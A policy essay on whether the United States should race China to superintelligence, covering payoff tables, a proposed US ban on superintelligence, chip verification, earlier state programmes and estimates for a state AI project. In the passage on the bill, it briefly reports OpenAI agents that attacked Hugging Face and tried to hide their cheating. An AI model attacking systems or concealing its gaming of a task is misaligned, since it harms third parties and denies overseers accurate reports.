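If AI gave no country a decisive advantage, the danger of war would mostly disappear, because few governments would start one over a technology they could catch up with later. There would also be no need to race. Companies could still lose control of an AI system, but the United States could compete in AI as it does in other industries, and Katzke and Futerman don't object to that kind of competition.

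Suppose instead that the advantage is real but the Chinese government doesn't believe in it. The United States could still have a reason to race, despite the argument that it would have none, because the Chinese government could change its mind and an American official might want to finish before it did. The risk of war would stay low until China changed its mind, but the dangers to control and to democracy would be as great as before, because neither depends on what China believes.

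The assumption that governments care mainly about survival also matters, because a leader who wanted to dominate other countries might accept some risk of disaster in exchange for a lasting victory. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," Trump said in September, though he was using "superintelligence" to mean AI in general.

A government that cares only about survival may still race if it thinks racing is less risky than holding back. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent chance of losing control. It sees a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States holds back, and considers that outcome just as bad, so it goes ahead. If an agreement cut the chance of China building it to 5 percent, the United States would hold back.

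The argument therefore refutes the confident case for racing, but not a more cautious case that superintelligence might be decisive, China might be building it, and the risk of disaster seems smaller than the risk of coming second.

### Holding back together

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also challenge this more cautious case. They doubt that the first country to build AGI would dominate the others. To do so, it might need to be many generations of AI ahead, and rivals who could steal or sabotage its models would probably prevent that.

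They also think racing would undermine the safety research that is supposed to make racing acceptable. Tests for dangerous abilities are of little use if a developer is racing too hard to stop when a model fails one. If racing doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Even if they solved the technical problem, other problems would still need slow political work, such as agreeing with China on terms that would make a preventive war pointless.

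Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's most useful point is that by racing to AGI, the United States would convince Chinese leaders that they had to race too. The pair did not think the two countries were already racing in 2025, since governments were investing relatively little in frontier models and many of the best models were open-weight.

Both pairs of authors describe the choice with a simple table of payoffs. The numbers are only illustrations, and what matters is their order.

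| Result for one country | Usual case for racing | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Katzke and Futerman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries hold back | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| It races and the rival holds back | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back and the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| How likely the rival must be to hold back before restraint pays | Restraint never pays | More than 1 in 3 | More than 1 in 9 |

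The last row follows from the others. With the payoffs from Katzke and Futerman, if the chance that the rival holds back is *p*, restraint is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is one-ninth. The usual case for racing is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. The other two columns are trust dilemmas, in which a country does best by copying its rival.

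Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with the prisoner's dilemma and adjust its payoffs as they argue. Once they account for the dangers of a race and their doubts about dominance, mutual restraint and racing alone both have a payoff of 3. Racing is still never worse than restraint, and it is better if the rival races. Restraint becomes the better choice only at the final step, where they raise the payoff for mutual restraint to 5 because cooperation would reduce the risks further. Their conclusion therefore depends on cooperation working well.

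They suggest shared safety tests, joint research and agreements not to build certain systems, with economic sanctions for governments that break them, but admit that there are few concrete proposals for enforcement. They are less sure about deterrence, in which states threaten to sabotage each other's most advanced projects, because it might buy time but could also end in missile strikes. They take no position on whether a country should race if its rival is certain to do so regardless.

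### A ban in one country

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which, without waiting for a treaty, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of the most advanced AI in the United States.

The sponsors changed the threshold for the ban while preparing the bill. An early summary from Sanders's office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That would have banned AGI, and arguably some models already on sale. When the sponsors introduced the bill, their press release, which the Orlando Advocate reposted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, described AI that "exceeds" human abilities across most domains.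 Both versions also cover a system capable of disempowering humanity or overthrowing the US government. The new wording exempts AI that only matches human abilities, but a court would still have to decide whether to compare a system with an average person or with the best expert in each field.

The pause would last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans to the department before developing a model and get its approval before releasing it to the public. The bill would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics" of superintelligence, which Roll Call lists as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people or modify their own functions. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July tried to hide their cheating, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats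 ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), so a strict official might decide that they already meet this description.

People who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve permanently.

Several employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill, but the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. It had not become law by early December, and it will lapse when the new Congress meets in January unless both houses pass it first. If it lapses, the sponsors can reintroduce it. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*,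 they had said that it should be a top priority if Democrats won both houses, which Democrats have since done. Trump could still veto it, and he told the UN that his government would encourage superintelligence (again meaning AI in general), "not rein it in".

The main objection is that the bill would stop only American companies. Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a compulsory pause without an international agreement. In the earlier example, the best Chinese laboratory is eight months behind. If the new department needed 18 months to open, hire experts and finish its rules, and the Chinese laboratory kept up its pace, that laboratory would be ten months ahead when the pause ended. It might slow down without new American models to learn from, and the bill directs the government to use export controls and seek agreements abroad. But the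 bill doesn't make the American pause depend on what China does.

Some company leaders say they would accept restraint if others did. A press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, quotes Amodei as "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow AI development if other countries slowed down too. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too. These promises are easy to make while nobody can check whether others have slowed down or paused.

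### What inspectors would have to show

An agreement would need a way for each country to check that the other had stopped. Katzke and Futerman think the evidence could be far from perfect. Under the payoffs they assume, a one-in-nine chance that the rival was complying would be enough to justify stopping. Someone who thinks racing is less dangerous would want much better evidence. If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, inspections alone would not be enough, because a country would gain by cheating even if it knew that its rival had stopped. It would also have to expect that, if inspectors caught it, it would be punished or its rival would quickly start racing again.

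Inspectors who see enough to confirm that a country is complying with a treaty may also see military secrets, and the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this is why arms control treaties are rare. Treaties are most likely to succeed when a weapon is easy to distinguish from civilian technology and isn't integrated into the rest of the economy. General-purpose AI meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need the very largest data centres and nobody would be using its product yet.

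That seems too optimistic. Companies use their largest data centres to train and run the models they sell, so a satellite photograph can show that a data centre exists but not what its chips are calculating. And if two summaries of the same bill can put the threshold for superintelligence in different places, rival governments will find it hard to agree which training runs to forbid.

Belfield describes tools that would help show what the chips are doing. Governments could register every advanced chip under its own number and carry out random audits to check that none had gone missing. An auditor could also send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. If a chip didn't respond in time, it might be running undeclared training. The test would not reveal the contents of the chip's work to the auditor. Future chips might be designed so that they could not start a large training run until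 every party to the agreement had approved it with a digital signature, but this needs more research and would not work on chips already in use.

To answer the objection about handing over the lead, the inspectors would have to account for nearly all the advanced chips in both countries, including smuggled ones, and show that no large group of them was training a forbidden model. They would also have to work quickly. American companies with an eight-month lead could start again with most of it intact if the inspectors discovered secret Chinese training after two months, but could have lost it all if the discovery took ten.

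An agreement based on counting chips would get harder to verify over time. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a given model needs, and developers may learn to spread one training run across many smaller sites. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that these changes would make cheating harder to detect. The agreement would have to keep lowering its limits until it covered data centres too small and too numerous to inspect.

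Katzke and Futerman consider political will a bigger obstacle than technology. In September, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called for an agreement with China on basic inspections. China would want to inspect American data centres in return. Belfield hoped to build such a system on the Biden administration's reporting rules, which covered large training runs, data centres and safety tests. Those rules are gone, so the United States would have to rebuild some of this reporting before it could offer China the information it wanted.

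## What earlier state technology programmes achieved

Supporters and opponents of a state AI project disagree about how well a government would run one, and four earlier programmes give some evidence. The Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. In the 1980s, Japan's Fifth Generation programme and America's Strategic Computing Initiative tried to produce intelligent machines. The Human Genome Project set out to read all of human DNA, and its scientists ended up competing with a private company.

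### The Manhattan Project

In December 1938, two chemists in Berlin discovered that uranium atoms could split. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that this could lead to extremely powerful bombs and that Germany might already be working on them. Roosevelt appointed a committee, but by the spring of 1940 it had set aside only $6,000, according to Cirincione's *History of the Nuclear World, Part I*. Work sped up in 1941, after British scientists calculated that a bomb could be ready in time to affect the war. The army took charge in the summer of 1942, and in September it put Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the Pentagon's construction, in command.

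The Manhattan Project grew very fast. Its payroll peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, according to a once-secret personnel report used in Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013). Turnover was high, and at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington state, a fifth of the construction workers quit or lost their jobs every month. The contractors made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946, and Wellerstein thinks probably half a million people worked on the bomb before the war ended.

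The Manhattan Project cost $1.89 billion from 1942 to 1945, about 0.6 percent of US spending on the war, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. More than four-fifths went to the factories at Hanford and at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where scientists designed the bomb, cost $74 million, or 4 percent of the total.

The factories were expensive because the material was so hard to make. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs, and it is chemically identical to the rest. The alternative was plutonium, which engineers would have to make in a nuclear reactor, and nobody had built one yet. In May 1942 there were three candidate methods for separating uranium and one for making plutonium. According to Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (2010), an official history for the US Energy Department, the government's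 scientific advisers couldn't tell which would work, so they recommended all four. In November officials dropped one of the uranium methods, the centrifuge, and went ahead with full-scale plants for the other three without building pilot plants first. Groves told DuPont to start on the plutonium works on 1 December, a day before Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction.

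Officials were not especially good at predicting which methods would work best. In November they ranked gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through very fine barriers, below a method that used magnets. Within weeks a review committee had put gaseous diffusion first and doubted that the magnetic method could produce enough uranium to matter. Engineers needed both methods for the Hiroshima bomb, and passed the uranium through one plant after another. The centrifuge, which officials had abandoned, is now the standard way to enrich uranium. These misjudgements did little harm because Groves had enough money to back several methods at once.

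Groves spent most of the Manhattan Project's money through private contractors. DuPont built and ran Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, while Tennessee Eastman and Union Carbide each ran a uranium plant at Oak Ridge. DuPont's managers were reluctant, telling Groves that mass-producing plutonium by 1945 was possible only under the best of circumstances and that they thought the chances were low. The government owned the plants, set the goal and carried the risk. None of these companies already had a bomb business to protect, so they were probably easier to direct than a modern AI company would be.

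### The German effort and the Soviet spies

The scientists who pressed for the Manhattan Project were afraid that Hitler would get the bomb first. Their fear was reasonable at the time, since the Germans had discovered fission and had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines they had seized. Groves sent the Alsos mission into Europe behind the Allied armies to find out how far the Germans had got. In November 1944 its investigators read documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb and wasn't close to one. Gosling writes that the Germans were little nearer to a weapon at the end of the war than at the beginning, because their government never settled on a coherent strategy.

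The American project carried on, spending another $529 million between December 1944 and August 1945, about 30 percent of its total up to then. These numbers come from monthly figures in the official history, which a reader posted under Wellerstein's article. Some of the money must have gone on commitments that were hard to cancel, and the war with Japan continued. But the original reason for the hurry had gone, and only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have resigned over it. Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known that the Germans would fail.

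The Soviet Union, then an ally, did have good information about the American work. Los Alamos National Laboratory names four wartime spies on its website: the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, the army machinist David Greenglass and the army technician Oscar Seborer, whose part became public only in 2019. Hall volunteered his services to Soviet intelligence in November 1944. The FBI learned of this in the early 1950s but dropped the matter, according to OSTI, the Energy Department's technical archive, because the evidence came from decoded Soviet messages that the government didn't want to reveal in court. Fuchs had come to Los Alamos with a British team that Britain had vetted, which is a warning to anyone planning an AI project with allies. The other three were Americans, so excluding the British would not have prevented all the leaks.

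When President Truman told Stalin in July 1945 that the United States had a powerful new weapon, Stalin barely reacted. His intelligence services had been receiving reports on the project since 1942. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Atomic Legacy of the Project Y Spies* (2020) credits the spies with enabling Soviet scientists to copy the American plutonium bomb, though their information about the hydrogen bomb was worthless. The Nuclear Museum agrees that the stolen secrets helped the Soviet Union build the atomic bomb sooner and more cheaply. Historians usually put the time saved at a year or two.

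The United States first tested an atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and the Soviet Union on 29 August 1949, so the American lead lasted four years and six weeks. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw the government's wartime science, had forecast in September 1944 that it would last no more than three or four years. Officials who met industrialists in June 1945 left with estimates of three to ten years. Bush and Conant were about right, though they didn't know how much the Soviet Union was learning from its spies.

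An AI lead would probably survive a theft for less than the four years that the American nuclear monopoly lasted. Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a bomb design, but the Soviets still had to mine uranium, build reactors and extract plutonium, and Wellerstein has seen estimates that this took about 600,000 people. Someone who stole model weights would need only chips to run them on.

### Scientists who wanted a say

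Secrecy helped Groves move fast. Gosling calls it a blessing in disguise because it let Groves make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics, and money was available as long as the White House backed him. Secrecy also left very few people in a position to object. Many employees learned from the radio, after the bombing of Hiroshima, what they had been making.

Some of the Chicago scientists did object. In June 1945 a committee under the physicist James Franck argued that an arms race would be inevitable if the United States bombed Japan without first demonstrating the weapon somewhere uninhabited. The Franck Report described international control as the only way to stop such a race. Over lunch on 31 May, Truman's advisers on the bomb had already discussed and rejected a demonstration, worried that the bomb might not go off or that the Japanese might move American prisoners into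 the area. Four senior scientists from the project, including Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, reviewed the Franck Report and concluded that no technical demonstration would make Japan surrender. On 21 June the advisers again recommended using the bomb without warning.

In July, Leo Szilard, a physicist who had helped write Einstein's letter, made another appeal, in a petition signed by seventy scientists. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen the surrender terms and refused them, and to make the decision himself. The petition went through army channels and never reached Truman.

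The scientists had more success after the war, when they could argue in public. A bill of October 1945 would have kept a strong military role in managing nuclear research and punished breaches of security with ten years in prison. Many scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge campaigned against it, and Truman withdrew his support. The Atomic Energy Act, which he signed on 1 August 1946 over objections from Groves, put the whole enterprise under a commission of five civilians, who took over on 1 January 1947. Efforts at international control were much less successful. The United States proposed it at the United Nations in June 1946, but wanted inspections in place before it gave up its bombs. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first, and the plan had failed by early 1947.

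The dissenters therefore had almost no effect on how the government used the bomb, but they had considerable influence on who controlled it afterwards. This seems to be because Congress and the press could take part in the debate over control but not in the earlier one over use.

### Two attempts at intelligent machines

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation programme in 1982. Its researchers, many on loan from eight Japanese electronics companies, worked in a new institute in Tokyo. They hoped to build computers that could translate languages, understand speech and give expert advice, and the ministry hoped Japan would stop following IBM.

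The planners based their project on logic programming. A logic program is a set of facts and rules from which the computer works out conclusions, whereas an ordinary program is a list of instructions. Given the facts that Ann is Bob's mother and Bob is Carl's father, and a rule defining a grandmother, the computer can conclude that Ann is Carl's grandmother. The planners thought a machine with enough rules, and hundreds of processors applying them at once, would begin to reason.

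After ten years and more than 50 billion yen, or about $400 million at the time, the institute had working parallel machines and software for them. But it had no intelligent computer, and hardly anyone wanted to buy what it had made. Ordinary workstations had become so fast that special hardware for logic was no longer worth its price. In 1992 the ministry offered the software free to anyone. Many researchers had also concluded that people couldn't write down enough rules by hand to capture what an expert or a child knows. The AI systems that eventually handled translation and speech learned from data instead. The planners were right about parallel processing, which today's AI chips also use.

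Japan's announcement of the programme alarmed other governments. Japan had invited Britain to take part, and a British delegation went to Tokyo in October 1981 to discuss it, but Britain started its own programme. In the United States, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, used the Japanese challenge to win money for the Strategic Computing Initiative, which began in 1983.

DARPA spread its money more widely than the Japanese ministry. *Computer technology*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a ten-year, billion-dollar effort involving many companies and university groups. They worked on computer designs, chips made of gallium arsenide instead of silicon, and three military applications: a robotic vehicle for the army, an electronic assistant for air force pilots and battle-management software for the navy. The theory was that better chips would allow better computers, which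 would run better AI software, which would make the applications work.

The applications were partly a sales pitch. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing research, thought nobody could predict which uses the research would lead to. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, also knew the outcome was uncertain, but he was willing to promise specific machines. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* attributes much of his success in selling the programme to Washington to this willingness. As a result of his promises, the researchers had deadlines for things they didn't know how to build.

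By 1987 the army's vehicle could follow a test road near Denver at up to about 20 kilometres an hour, but it had trouble with shadows. The navy got some useful planning software. Silicon remained the standard material for computer chips. In the late 1980s a new head of DARPA's computing office cut its AI funding sharply, and the rest of the programme shifted to fast computers in general. Thinking Machines, the best-known maker of parallel computers that DARPA supported, went bankrupt in 1994.

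In *ARPA and SCI*, a review of the main history of the programme, Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), Gwern calls the results mixed and suggests that it was too early for many of the goals. For example, in 1989 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University trained a small neural network to steer a robot van, which DARPA had helped to pay for, using examples of a person's driving. AI companies train the same kind of model today, but computers then were thousands of times too slow to take the method much further. Chips needed decades more progress, which a billion dollars of funding could not replace.

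### A public project with a private rival

The US government formally began the Human Genome Project in October 1990 to determine the order of the roughly three billion chemical letters in human DNA. It planned to spend $3 billion over 15 years. The National Institutes of Health and the Energy Department ran the American part, and laboratories in Britain, France, Germany, Japan and later China joined. The laboratories first divided the DNA into large pieces whose positions they knew, then broke each piece into fragments small enough for a machine to read. This method was slow, but it made errors easier to find.

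In May 1998 Craig Venter, who had once worked at the National Institutes of Health, announced that a new company, soon named Celera, would sequence the human genome in three years for about $300 million. He planned to skip the mapping, break up the whole genome at once and have computers fit the fragments together. The public project was halfway through its schedule and had finished less than a tenth of the genome.

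Within days the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, roughly doubled its funding for the public project's main British laboratory. American officials brought the finishing date forward from 2005 to 2003 and decided to publish a rough draft first. They also concentrated the work in a few large centres and bought the newest sequencing machines from a sister company of Celera. The public project and Celera announced their drafts together at the White House on 26 June 2000. The public scientists declared their version complete in April 2003, more than two years early and for $2.7 billion in 1991 prices, a little under budget. About 8 percent of the genome was still missing, and other researchers filled most of that gap in 2022.

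Celera's apparent tenfold cost advantage over the public genome project rests on an unfair comparison. Under a 1996 agreement, the public laboratories posted new sequences online within a day, and Celera lowered its costs by using them in its own assembly. The public budget also paid for maps, better machines and work on other species. Celera did make the public project faster.

Celera sold subscriptions to its database, restricted what users could pass on and applied for patents on genes. The public project's sequence was free for anyone to use, so Celera's version became harder to sell as the free one improved. In 2005 the company gave up the subscription business and released its data. The economist Heidi Williams later compared genes that Celera had sequenced first with genes that were public from the start. She found 20 to 30 percent less subsequent research and product development on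 Celera's genes, even though the public project usually sequenced the same genes within two years.

Of the four cases, this one best supports the argument for a public AI laboratory as a counterweight to companies. The public scientists kept the results open without a monopoly, but they needed enough money to stay close to the private leader, and they had an eight-year head start.

### Comparing the four

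| Programme | Was the goal known to be reachable? | Was there a commercial market? | Did the state choose the technical route? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | In theory, but perhaps not during the war | No | Yes, but it paid for several methods at once |
| Fifth Generation, 1982–92 | No | Yes, for computers | Yes, one main approach |
| Strategic Computing, 1983–93 | No | Yes for chips and computers, hardly any for the military systems | It set the goals and backed several approaches |
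| Human Genome Project, 1990–2003 | Yes, with enough time and money | A small one, which grew | Yes, and it kept its method but changed the schedule |

The first column fits the results best. By 1942 physicists had good reason to think a bomb would work if someone could make the material, and by 1990 biologists could already read short stretches of DNA. In both cases the remaining problem was mostly scale, which money and organisation could solve. In 1982, by contrast, nobody knew what would make a machine intelligent, and neither government could find out by spending more.

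Commercial markets caused trouble for two of the state programmes. Companies selling ordinary computers improved them so fast that the Japanese institute's special machines were out of date by the time they were finished. In the genome race, the market attracted a private rival with better methods, though the public scientists could copy some of them. Groves had no such competition, because the government was the only possible buyer for an atomic bomb.

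The choice of technical approach seems to matter less than the other two points. Groves and DARPA both backed several approaches, but only Groves got what he wanted. Backing several approaches helps when at least one of them can work. The Japanese planners, who chose one approach to an unsolved problem, had the least room to recover from a mistake.

These four programmes don't give a reliable success rate. Two of them succeeded, but all four were chosen because they are famous or resemble AI, and a different list would give a different rate. Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union also had wartime atomic bomb programmes, and including them would lower the rate because none had produced a bomb by 1945. Adding the Soviet test of 1949 and the American moon landing of 1969 would raise it again. Four cases are also too few to separate the three explanations, since the two programmes that failed each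 faced both an unsolved problem and a busy market.

Frontier AI doesn't match any one row of the table. Training a larger model is a known technique, as reading DNA was in 1990, and companies already sell the results. But whether that technique leads to superintelligence is still an open question, as machine intelligence was in 1982. A government that wanted a model somewhat better than today's best would face a problem like the Human Genome Project's, while one that wanted superintelligence by a fixed date might face a problem like the Fifth Generation project's.

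### What carries over from the bomb

Politicians and commentators compare AI with the atomic bomb far more often than with computers or genes. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, although she finds one of them partly useful. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide alone to release a model that might eventually help to harm millions of people. She thinks this comparison rightly draws attention to the danger of leaving such decisions to one person.

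The comparison between nuclear weapons and AI is limited because they cause harm differently. A nuclear weapon kills people directly, within minutes of a leader's order, while a released model does its damage later, when people use it for an attack or a fraud that its developer may never have foreseen. Controlling the bomb mainly means controlling one decision, but someone has to monitor an AI model for as long as people use it. Nationalising the developer would also not prevent one person from deciding, because it could transfer the decision from a chief executive to the president.

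Being first also means something different for AI than it did for the bomb. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* points out that a country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, and even a crude one changes how other countries treat it, whereas the strategic value of AI increases by degrees. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years after 1945. A country that led in AI by four months would have a better model than its rivals, but they would still have good ones. The bomb is a closer match for the superintelligence Aschenbrenner imagines, but its history can't show whether he is right.

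Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* raises an objection that matters more for a state project. The US government started the bomb programme, ran it throughout and understood the science, whereas companies did the work first in AI. Groves hired private firms for a task that none of them had begun, and the planners of the other three programmes also started their own work rather than taking over someone else's. So none of the four is a precedent for taking control of several large companies that are already ahead and keeping their staff working just as well afterwards, which is the hardest part of a centralised AI project.

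Some lessons from Los Alamos apply even if AI has little in common with the bomb. Officials can be badly wrong about how close a rival is, and a large project can keep going after the reason for it has disappeared. Strict secrecy kept the work from the American public more successfully than from Soviet intelligence. The scientists who wanted a say over the bomb waited until it was nearly finished, and by then the decision-makers no longer needed their help.

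## Could a state project outpace private firms?

A state project would start in an industry that is already moving fast. The usual reason to think it could move faster is that it could have more compute. The government could buy more chips or pool the chips that companies already have, and these two approaches would have quite different effects.

### What a Manhattan-sized budget would buy

The most detailed estimate is Berg and Ho's *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (2025), written for Epoch AI. They imagine a project, started by the US government, that pools private companies' compute in one organisation and spends as large a share of national income as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak. That share was 0.4 percent for the Manhattan Project, or about $122 billion a year in today's economy, and 0.8 percent for Apollo, or about $244 billion.

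Berg and Ho take the larger sum, assume three years of spending, and set aside a fifth of the money for costs other than hardware. In 2025 a dollar spent on Nvidia's H100 chip bought about 22 billion calculations a second, and they expect that number to rise by 30 percent a year. They count only 40 percent of the theoretical maximum, because chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data. They then double the total, because chips work twice as fast when they use less precise numbers. If the project used all its chips for 100 days to train one model, it would do about 1.2 × 10²⁹ calculations.

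Their second method starts from Nvidia's sales. If American companies kept buying AI hardware on trend, they would spend about $230 billion a year on average, and a project that took over nearly all of that spending would have the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips. Those chips could do about 3 × 10²⁹ calculations in 100 days. Berg and Ho's final estimate is a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ calculations by the end of 2027, about 500 times the largest at the time they wrote. An earlier Epoch report examined whether the industry could reach roughly that size by the end of the decade.

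In the second method, the speed-up comes from pooling chips that American companies were going to buy anyway. The training run would be so large because one project had nearly all of them, while the country as a whole would have about as many as before.

Berg and Ho think electricity would be a smaller problem than chips. The project would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average use of 5.7. But American power companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027, and Berg and Ho think the government could concentrate enough of it in one place by using the Defense Production Act to put the project's orders first. If that failed, they would have the government requisition electricity from existing plants near two planned data centres, in Texas and Pennsylvania. That is legally doubtful, because the Act no longer authorises requisitioning property. Officials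 could still try to use its powers to prioritise orders and allocate scarce supplies, but the power companies could challenge them in court.

Berg and Ho assume ample money and political support, so their figure is closer to what factories and power stations would allow than to what a government would achieve. They warn that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, that the extra demand could raise prices, and that developers need time for test runs before a very large one. They neither recommend nor predict such a project. Their date can no longer be met, because nobody had started such a project by December 2026 and three years of buying won't fit into the thirteen months that remain.

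### How much the state could add

Private spending has grown so much that a Manhattan-sized budget no longer looks large. Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned, after their first-quarter results, to spend as much as $725 billion on capital projects in 2026. An Apollo-sized programme would be a third of that, and a Manhattan-sized one a sixth. By the end of October, the four companies' plans had risen to about $740 billion. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, includes as much as $88 billion more for SpaceX, which now includes xAI, for a total of $828 billion.

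The comparison slightly overstates the companies' advantage. Their capital spending is worldwide, it includes warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, and many of the AI chips will serve customers instead of training new models. A state project could use every chip for research. Even so, five large companies (with Oracle in place of SpaceX) spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a* (2026). That is nearly as much as the Apollo-sized programme would spend in a year.

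If the government added $244 billion to the original $725 billion and every dollar bought as much compute as before, the country would have a third more new compute. The compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate a one-third increase takes about eleven weeks. That gain would have some value to a government that fears losing a race, but it would be a small return on the most expensive research programme in American history.

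The real gain would probably be smaller, because money can't always buy chips. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* names shortages of chips and energy among the most credible reasons for compute growth to slow. If chip factories already sell all they can make, a new buyer with $244 billion mostly raises prices or delays other buyers' orders. The government has more to offer through permits, power lines and rules on whose orders come first, but it could also use those to speed up private companies without a national project.

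Public money would matter more if private money ran out, and investors have become nervous. In the first nine months of 2026, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle put $556.9 billion into capital spending but generated only $542.9 billion in cash, according to a Reuters analysis in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026). It was the first such shortfall since 2011. In a Bank of America survey in November, 52 percent of fund managers expected at least one of the biggest AI spenders to announce a cut within six months. The companies' customers seemed calmer. None of the 180 senior technology executives PYMNTS surveyed at large American companies between May and July planned to cut their AI budget.

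If the four firms did cut their plans by a third, an Apollo-sized programme would roughly fill the gap. Keeping up the existing pace of progress may justify the spending, but it doesn't show that the state could go faster.

### Merging three developers

Pooling compute doesn't require new chips. Berg and Ho estimate that bringing American compute under one organisation would give that organisation four to five times as much as the largest existing project has, and would move the growth of training compute forward by about a year.

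A simple example shows where the year comes from. If three developers with equal amounts of compute merge, the new organisation has three times as much as each had before. If compute grows fourfold a year, a single developer would have needed almost ten months to triple its own, so the merger brings the next size of training run forward by that much. This gain happens only once, and afterwards the merged project's compute grows at the same rate as before unless it gets more money.

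Ten months of compute growth gives less than ten months of progress, because models also improve when researchers find better methods. Aschenbrenner estimates that compute and methods together produce a tenfold gain each year. At that rate, a threefold gain takes just under six months, so tripling compute alone gives about six months of progress.

| Equal developers merged | Gain in compute | Head start in compute, at fourfold growth a year | Head start in overall progress, at tenfold growth a year |
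|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 times | 6 months | 4 months |
| 3 | 3 times | 10 months | 6 months |
| 4 | 4 times | 12 months | 7 months |
| 5 | 5 times | 14 months | 8 months |

A real merger would take time to produce even this. The chips sit in different data centres, and a single training run works best when its chips are close together with very fast connections. The chips also differ in design. Google's own chips made up about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity in mid-2024, and engineers would have to rewrite software to use them alongside Nvidia's. In the meantime, the merged project could use the scattered chips for experiments, or to serve customers while it kept the best clusters for training.

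The merged project's head start would shrink if its search for better methods slowed. If improvements that used to take one year took two, the six-month head start would be gone in a little under two years, and the project would then fall behind where three separate developers would have been. If research slowed by only a quarter, the head start would last nearly four years. Research could also speed up, because the three teams would learn each other's secrets and have more compute for experiments. Whether merging would be faster therefore depends on how well the merged project would do research, and the evidence for that is much poorer than the evidence on chips.

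### What would slow it down

Pay is the most obvious problem. Most federal salaries are capped just below $200,000 a year, while Sam Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI researchers signing bonuses of $100 million. The government could avoid the cap by leaving researchers on a company's payroll, as it does at nearly all of the Energy Department's national laboratories, where contractors employ the staff. Replacing their company shares would be harder. People at Anthropic or OpenAI whose savings depend on the company's value would have less reason to stay once it stopped trying to make a profit. Nobody has measured how many would leave, since no government has taken over a frontier laboratory.

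In early 2025, top-secret clearances took about eight months on average, even excluding the slowest tenth. A clearance also normally requires American citizenship. Of the top fifth of AI researchers at American institutions in 2022, 38 percent had taken their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States, according to the think tank MacroPolo. Some of those who studied in China are now American citizens, but a project that required clearances for everyone would still start without a good part of its staff. It could instead clear only the few hundred people who did the most sensitive work, as Aschenbrenner suggests, but the other researchers would then have to work without knowing the project's most important results.

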